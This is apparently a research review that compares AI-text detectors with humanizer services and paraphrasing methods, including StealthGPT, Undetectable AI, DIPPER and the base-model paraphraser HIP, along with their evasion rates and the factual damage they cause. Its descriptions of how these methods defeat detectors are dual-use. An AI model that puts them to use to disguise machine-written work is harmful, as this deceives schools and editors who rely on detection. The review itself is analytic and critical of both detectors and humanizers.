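| Binoculars | 94.15 | 28.23 | 29.73 | 5.40 |
| Pangram Labs' model, no humanized training text | 100.00 | 95.74 | 73.07 | 0.27 |
| DAMAGE | 100.00 | 98.26 | 97.47 | 3.40 |

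At the default cut-offs, the extra training raised the detection rate on humanized text from 73% to 97%, but it also raised the false positive rate more than twelvefold. With both versions held to 5% false positives, the gain shrinks to 2.5 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from flagging text more readily. If people had written all of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers, the extra training would have raised the number of false alarms from roughly 200 to about 2,550.

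Training on all three tiers raised the false positive rate to 6.00%, so the researchers used only the top tier. They also say that DAMAGE generalizes to humanizers it wasn't trained on, but their main results don't separate those from the ones it was trained on.

The best evidence that the detector generalizes comes from an attack they built themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on humanized passages that their detector had missed, then used it to rewrite 2,000 AI essays. The detector still caught 93.2% of them at its default cut-off. This was only one round of attack, though, and a determined opponent could keep collecting the passages the detector misses and training on them.

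SynthID, Google's text watermark, did far worse in the same paper. Paraphrasing watermarked 200-token answers with DIPPER reduced the detection rate from 66.5% to 1.5%, at a 1% false positive rate.

### Turnitin's updates

Turnitin also trained its detector on rewritten text. The detector began to cover paraphrased AI text on 6 December 2023, according to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*. Turnitin (2024) says the new model's training data included AI text rewritten by AI paraphrasers, which the previous model's data had lacked. In the company's own tests, the detection rate on 1,768 such documents rose from 51.7% to 78.34%, while the false positive rate on about 720,000 student papers from before 2019 fell from 0.70% to 0.51%. The gain here therefore didn't come from flagging more documents of every kind, but the new model still missed more than a fifth of the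 paraphrased documents.

On 27 August 2025, Turnitin added detection of "AI bypasser" tools, its name for humanizers. Text that the model classifies as AI-generated and then altered by such a tool now counts toward the "AI-generated only" percentage in the teacher's report. Paraphrased text has had its own category since July 2024. Both features work only in English, and Turnitin aims to keep false positives under 1% by accepting that it will miss some AI writing. The company's release notes and FAQ give no detection rate for humanized text.

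### A test by outside researchers

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran a larger comparison at the University of Chicago and declared no conflicts of interest. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from six genres and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart for each passage. They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open one, a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output. The open detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on genre. The commercial detectors had far lower false positive rates.

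| Genre | Mean length in words | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.38 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 0.75 |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| News | 460 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Novels | 967 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Next, they ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, at its default setting. The table below gives false negative rates in percent, before and after humanizing. Each range runs from the AI model whose text was easiest to detect to the hardest of the four.

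| Genre | GPTZero before | GPTZero after | OriginalityAI before | OriginalityAI after | Pangram before | Pangram after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.5–5.0 | 63.5–67.8 | 0–1.6 | 4.1–8.9 | 0–0.5 | 2.5–5.0 |
| Restaurant reviews | 2.0–7.0 | 56.0–67.0 | 0–4.5 | 3.5–20.7 | 0–2.0 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Blogs | 0–4.5 | 44.5–58.5 | 0–2.1 | 2.3–4.1 | 0–1.0 | 0–2.0 |
| News | 0–1.7 | 35.3–56.7 | 0–1.0 | 4.4–7.4 | 0–0.3 | 1.3–3.7 |
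| Résumés | 0 | 25.5–69.3 | 0 | 4.7–9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Novels | 0–3.2 | 43.7–77.3 | 0–0.6 | 2.4–4.1 | 0 | 0 |

On average, weighted by the number of passages, GPTZero missed about 56% of the humanized text, OriginalityAI about 5% and Pangram about 1%. Pangram caught all 4,768 humanized résumés and novel excerpts. Longer text helped GPTZero much less, and it missed 77.3% of Claude Opus 4's humanized novel excerpts.

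These figures may overstate the detectors' accuracy. For the results before humanizing, Jabarian and Imas tuned a separate cut-off for each detector and genre on the same passages they then scored, which no school could do. The choice of cut-off can make a large difference. At a fixed cut-off of 0.5, OriginalityAI missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages before any humanizing. Jabarian and Imas don't state which cut-offs they used for the humanizer results, but OriginalityAI's low miss rates suggest tuned ones.

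They also capped the false positive rate, again on unhumanized text. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of any model's passages, and OriginalityAI missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the model. GPTZero missed every AI passage because it gave 0.71% of the human passages such high scores that no cut-off could separate them from AI text, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9%.

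Passages under 50 words were harder to classify. Pangram's false positive rate on them reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and Pangram missed 22% of the news items written by Claude Opus 4, though that seems to be two texts out of nine.

The main limitation of the humanizer result is that it rests on one tool, StealthGPT. StealthGPT was also in the top tier of humanizers whose output Pangram Labs had used to train DAMAGE, as described in a paper published seven months earlier. If Pangram's commercial product had similar training, its 1% result is weak evidence of how it would perform on humanizers absent from its training data.

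The researchers also did not measure whether StealthGPT preserved the meaning. In one of their examples, the source is an AI-written news story about a training bill that failed in the North Dakota Senate. The humanized version adds a state employee who is not in the source and later attributes the outcome to "a recent court loss".

### Stronger rewriting

A smaller study from the University of Missouri found that detectors performed worse and that their results clearly depended on the kind of rewriting. In March 2025, Alshammari and Rao collected DeepSeek's answers to 49 questions for *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. After an ordinary QuillBot paraphrase, three detectors (Copyleaks, GPTZero and QuillBot's own) still gave the answers average AI scores of 93% to 95%. Most detectors had failed in the fourteen-tool test two years earlier,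 which also used QuillBot to paraphrase. The two studies measured different things, and QuillBot may have changed, but the contrast is consistent with detector makers having improved at detecting plain paraphrases.

Copyleaks, QuillBot and GPTZero handled standard paraphrases better than rewriting meant to sound human. For answers written in DeepSeek's reasoning mode, a standard paraphrase lowered the three detectors' average scores to between 81% and 84%, while a "humanize" rewrite lowered them to 71% for Copyleaks, 58% for QuillBot and 52% for GPTZero. These are average scores, not shares of texts caught. An average of 52% could mean that GPTZero gave about half the texts high scores and the rest low ones, or that it scored all of them near the middle. With 49 texts, small differences between products mean little.

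*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) found that plain paraphrasing made AI text easier for some detectors to flag, while rewriting guided by a detector's scores still evaded detection. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) also found that light rewriting by a small model made AI text easier to flag.

By late 2025, a single plain paraphrase was no longer enough to evade the best commercial detector, but results depended heavily on which detector was used.

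## Humanizer services and base-model rewriters in 2026

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) partly explains which traits of a text drive the scores of trained detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram. It compares the base and assistant versions of the same language model. A base model is trained only to continue text, and further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions.

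### What the detectors respond to

The researchers had the base and assistant versions of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, continue the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages. They submitted only the continuations to GPTZero and Pangram. On average, GPTZero gave the base model's text a 96.7% probability of being human and the assistant's text 30.3%. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%. The gap was similar when an AI had written the first sentence and when the researchers used Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba.

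A machine wrote all of these continuations, so the two detectors can't be measuring machine authorship itself. They seem to respond to habits that a model picks up when it becomes an assistant. In a control experiment that supports this, the researchers trained the assistant further on ordinary web text, with no detector involved, and its continuations regained much of the human score they had lost. Neither result identifies the habits. The detectors' makers may have had little reason to train on anything but assistant text, since it presumably accounts for nearly all the AI text that people submit.

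The gap alone doesn't help a student cheat much, because a base model continues text and doesn't reliably write an essay on request. Xu and colleagues therefore turned base models into paraphrasers.

### A paraphraser built on a base model

In Humanization by Iterative Paraphrasing (HIP), an AI model first paraphrases human-written passages. The researchers then train a base model to turn these paraphrases back into the originals, keeping the training light so that the model still writes like a base model. The trained model paraphrases a text for ten rounds, feeding each output into the next, without using a detector.

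Xu and colleagues tested HIP and four earlier methods on 256 AI-written passages. They compared how human the detectors rated each rewrite with how well it kept the original meaning, which GPT-5-nano scored from 0 to 10. An 8-billion-parameter HIP model combined evasion with preserved meaning better than the larger DIPPER on both GPTZero and Pangram. DIPPER was the only earlier method that was still useful. Asking a model to paraphrase failed, as did StealthRL, a 2026 paraphraser trained against open-source detectors.

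DIPPER, a 2023 tool, may have outlasted the 2026 one because it learned to reproduce paragraphs by human translators. That would fit Xu and colleagues' explanation for HIP, that text looks human to these detectors when a model has trained directly on human writing. They don't make this connection, and nobody has tested it.

HIP's human scores rose over the ten rounds while its meaning ratings fell. The final ratings for five sample passages ranged from 3 to 9. The lowest was for a passage about the Carolina Panthers, in which HIP had made the quarterback, Cam Newton, the head coach. Both detectors had scored that passage as human before HIP rewrote it, so the rewrite did not help it evade them. A news story about a police training exercise got a 9 even though HIP had changed a date from 2016 to November 2018 and the police's quoted words from "clearly inappropriate" to "appalled". By its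 tenth round, DIPPER had also turned an abstract about the Brown measure, a concept from operator theory, into one about Brownian motion.

HIP didn't work on every model. When the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano on the same pairs through the company's fine-tuning service, its rewrites preserved the original meaning but still got low human scores. The researchers suspect, but couldn't check, that the service adds its own assistant training. The study also reports average probabilities rather than detection rates. GPTZero and Pangram supported the study with research credits, and both companies could train on HIP's output, much as Masrour and colleagues did with earlier humanizers.

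### A paid humanizer, and light editing with AI

Most people who want to disguise AI text would pay for a service rather than train a model. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested one such service, Undetectable AI, which advertises more than 22 million users. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to produce three versions of each: an edit based on the abstract alone, an edit based on the full article as well, and a new abstract written from the article. They then scored every text with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, before and after Undetectable AI rewrote it.

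Both detectors score texts from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a text as flagged if it scored at least 0.5. The table gives the percentage of 2023–25 texts that each detector flagged.

| Text | Pangram, before | Pangram, after | GPTZero, before | GPTZero, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 14.9 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Light AI edit of the abstract | 80.1 | 3.6 | 48.5 | 3.9 |
| All three AI versions together | 86.5 | 3.4 | 61.6 | 3.9 |

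The humanizer Undetectable AI raised Pangram's false negative rate from 13.5% to 96.6% and GPTZero's from 38.4% to 96.1%. Pangram flagged 3.4% of the humanized AI versions and 3.3% of the published abstracts, so its verdict was practically useless for telling them apart.

These rates are based on proxy labels. The researchers labelled every published abstract "human" and every Gemini version "AI" without verifying who wrote them. This is safe for 2013–15, and neither detector flagged any published abstracts from those years. But scientists publishing in 2023–25 may have used AI, so the 14.9% and 8.9% can't be treated as false positive rates.

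Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues link such differences to style, because texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher. But neither detector flagged any theology abstract from 2013–15, when theologians presumably wrote in much the same style, so real AI use seems at least as good an explanation.

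The labels matter most for the light edits. Pangram flagged 80.1% of the lightly edited abstracts. Those flags are correct if the abstracts count as AI text, with the other 19.9% missed, but they are false positives if the abstracts count as human text whose authors had help with the language. Changing the cut-off wouldn't have helped much, since Pangram still flagged 79.8% at 0.6.

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than cheating with a humanizer. This is true only where the rules allow the kind of editing they tested. Their prompt asked Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like", and they concede that the result was closer to rewriting than to correcting grammar. The finding is a good reason not to treat a flag as proof of ghostwriting, but it provides little evidence about the risk of using a spell-checker.

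The study measured the wording of the humanized abstracts but didn't check whether they still described the research correctly. Undetectable AI's versions averaged 229 words, up from 180, and used fewer long words and fewer words from a standard list of academic vocabulary. The more a text changed in these ways, the more its AI scores tended to fall. An abstract changed this much might get past a detector and still look odd to a journal editor.

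### Fancier words

Seth Layton and colleagues at the University of Florida got past detectors by making the vocabulary of AI-written text more complex. They presented their paper, *AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write a counterpart to each, and ran both sets through five popular commercial detectors.

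The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) reports that five detectors had false positive rates from 0.05% to 68.6% and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two of them did well. When the researchers then asked the models to write the papers with more complex vocabulary, reliability "fell dramatically". The university gives no figure for the fall, so it is hard to judge its claim that the change left the detectors basically useless.

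The two findings about vocabulary appear to conflict. Academic words were associated with higher AI scores in Karr and colleagues' data, but asking for more complex words helped the Florida team's AI papers pass. Karr and colleagues' result is only a correlation, and the two studies may have used different detectors. Perhaps any move away from a model's usual vocabulary helps text evade detection, but neither study tested that.

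In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI found much less variation among three detectors. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed at most 1% of the passages that leading models had written from a short prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When the models imitated five samples of an author's writing, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results. For imitated scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29%, the highest rates of any genre. Karr and colleagues and the Florida team tested only scholarly prose, so detectors may do better on blogs or fiction than they did in those tests.

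### Whether the facts survive

In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked what humanizers do to names, numbers and quotations. They used the AI Humanizer Benchmark, a public leaderboard that runs 33 AI-written texts a month through 11 commercial services and publishes the 363 outputs with scores from seven commercial detectors. The texts include essays, blog posts, marketing copy, business emails and news articles. In October 2026, the mean probability of human authorship across the seven detectors ranged from 0.13 for the weakest service to 0.96 for the strongest. StealthGPT averaged 0.60, although Pangram had almost always caught its output in Jabarian and Imas' 2025 test.

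A program listed the numbers, dates, names of people and organizations, and quoted phrases of at least three words in each source, then checked whether each item appeared unchanged in the rewrite. Twenty of the 33 sources contained at least one of these items. Each service changed or dropped at least one item in 35% to 65% of those 20 documents. Twenty documents are too few to rank the services reliably. For each of the two services at 65%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 82%.

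The services did the most damage to quotations. None kept more than four of the sources' 15 quoted phrases word for word. Only six of the 15 were statements by named people, and rewording those attributes to them words they didn't say. The other nine included placeholder achievements in a cover-letter template, the term "discretionary time off", and sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which can be reworded without making the text false.

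Even with quotations excluded, the 11 services altered a number or name in 11% to 58% of the documents that contained one, and ten of them did so in at least 20%.

The program raises some false alarms and misses some real errors. A second AI system audited a sample and agreed with 26 of 31 alarms, but no human checked either system's judgments. In one missed error, a service changed advice to rest "2–3 days before the event" into advice to take it easy the day before. The program passed the change because it counted the word "second" in "a second ride," elsewhere in the text, as a 2.

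Across the 11 services, the correlation between the share of items a service kept and its mean human probability was −0.46, so the services that evaded best tended to do more damage. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.65 to 0.08, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. The weakest evader altered something in 55% of documents, while a service whose mean human probability was 0.87 did so in 35%. Eleven services are too few to rule out a trade-off. The result also does not conflict with HIP's drift over ten rounds, since running one paraphraser for longer is different from comparing 11 products that may work in different ways.

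### Conflicting results for Undetectable AI

Undetectable AI was the weakest evader on the October leaderboard, with a score of 0.13, but it got about 96% of AI-written abstracts past both detectors in Karr and colleagues' August study.

The studies' different measures can't explain the gap. Karr and colleagues counted texts on one side of a cut-off, while the leaderboard figure is an average. If human probabilities average 0.13, at most 26% of them can be 0.5 or higher, because 26% at 0.5 would produce that average even if all the others were zero. Pangram's scores for the humanized 2023–25 abstracts correspond to a human probability of about 0.97. If one of seven detectors scored that high, it would add about 0.14 to the average, which is more than the full 0.13.

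So something else changed between the two tests, and there are several candidates:

- **Genre.** Karr and colleagues used published abstracts, while the leaderboard uses mostly everyday writing.
- **Version and settings.** Karr and colleagues used version 11 of Undetectable AI, set for doctoral-level articles. Wang and colleagues don't report which version or settings the leaderboard used.
- **Detectors.** Wang and colleagues don't name the seven detectors. Even if Pangram was among them, it may have been a newer version. Pangram announced version 3.2 in February 2026, according to Thai (2026), in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, and Epoch AI was already testing version 3.3.2 in June.

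Any of these could be responsible, alone or together. To separate them, someone would have to run the same texts through the same version of the service and score the results with both sets of detectors, which nobody seems to have done. Until someone does, neither the 96% nor the 0.13 is a safe estimate of how well Undetectable AI works in general.

### Makers' claims and newer methods

Detector makers do not appear to have replied directly to these studies, but their marketing claims about humanizers are far more optimistic than Karr and colleagues' results. GPTZero claims, based on a single ChatGPT essay, that it can "clearly spot" Undetectable AI's output. GPTZero also claims to catch AI text that an open-source paraphraser has rewritten and that Pangram classifies as human. Its label for such text, "Possible AI Paraphrasing", is still a beta feature, according to GPTZero's support page.

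Pangram claims that its detector withstands humanizers and catches the more fluent ones more often. When it released version 3.3, the company acknowledged that some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. It claims that version 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 commercial humanizers, according to *Pangram 4 review* by the software company eesel AI. But in Karr and colleagues' study of recent abstracts, version 3.2 caught 3.4% of Undetectable AI's output. Pangram may have improved greatly, or its test may have used easier texts or humanizers it had trained on. An outside test of version 4 on the same abstracts would help show which explanation is right.

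*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make detection depend less on wording, because humanizers change a text's style more than its content. A language model makes two altered versions of the suspect text, one that keeps the main ideas in plain wording and one that keeps the style but removes the ideas. An existing detector scores the original and both versions, and a classifier combines the three scores. On text altered by human editors, commercial tools and language models, this improved AUROC by 22.3% over a strong earlier detector.

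Wang and colleagues used Jev, a general-purpose decision model, to judge who had produced each text. They tested it on 92 passages from US federal agencies and on AI drafts of the same passages, rewritten by an open-weight humanizer. Jev's AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.654 for Binoculars and 0.650 for RADAR. But at a cut-off of 0.5, it misclassified 24% of the human passages as AI, which would be far too many for a school.
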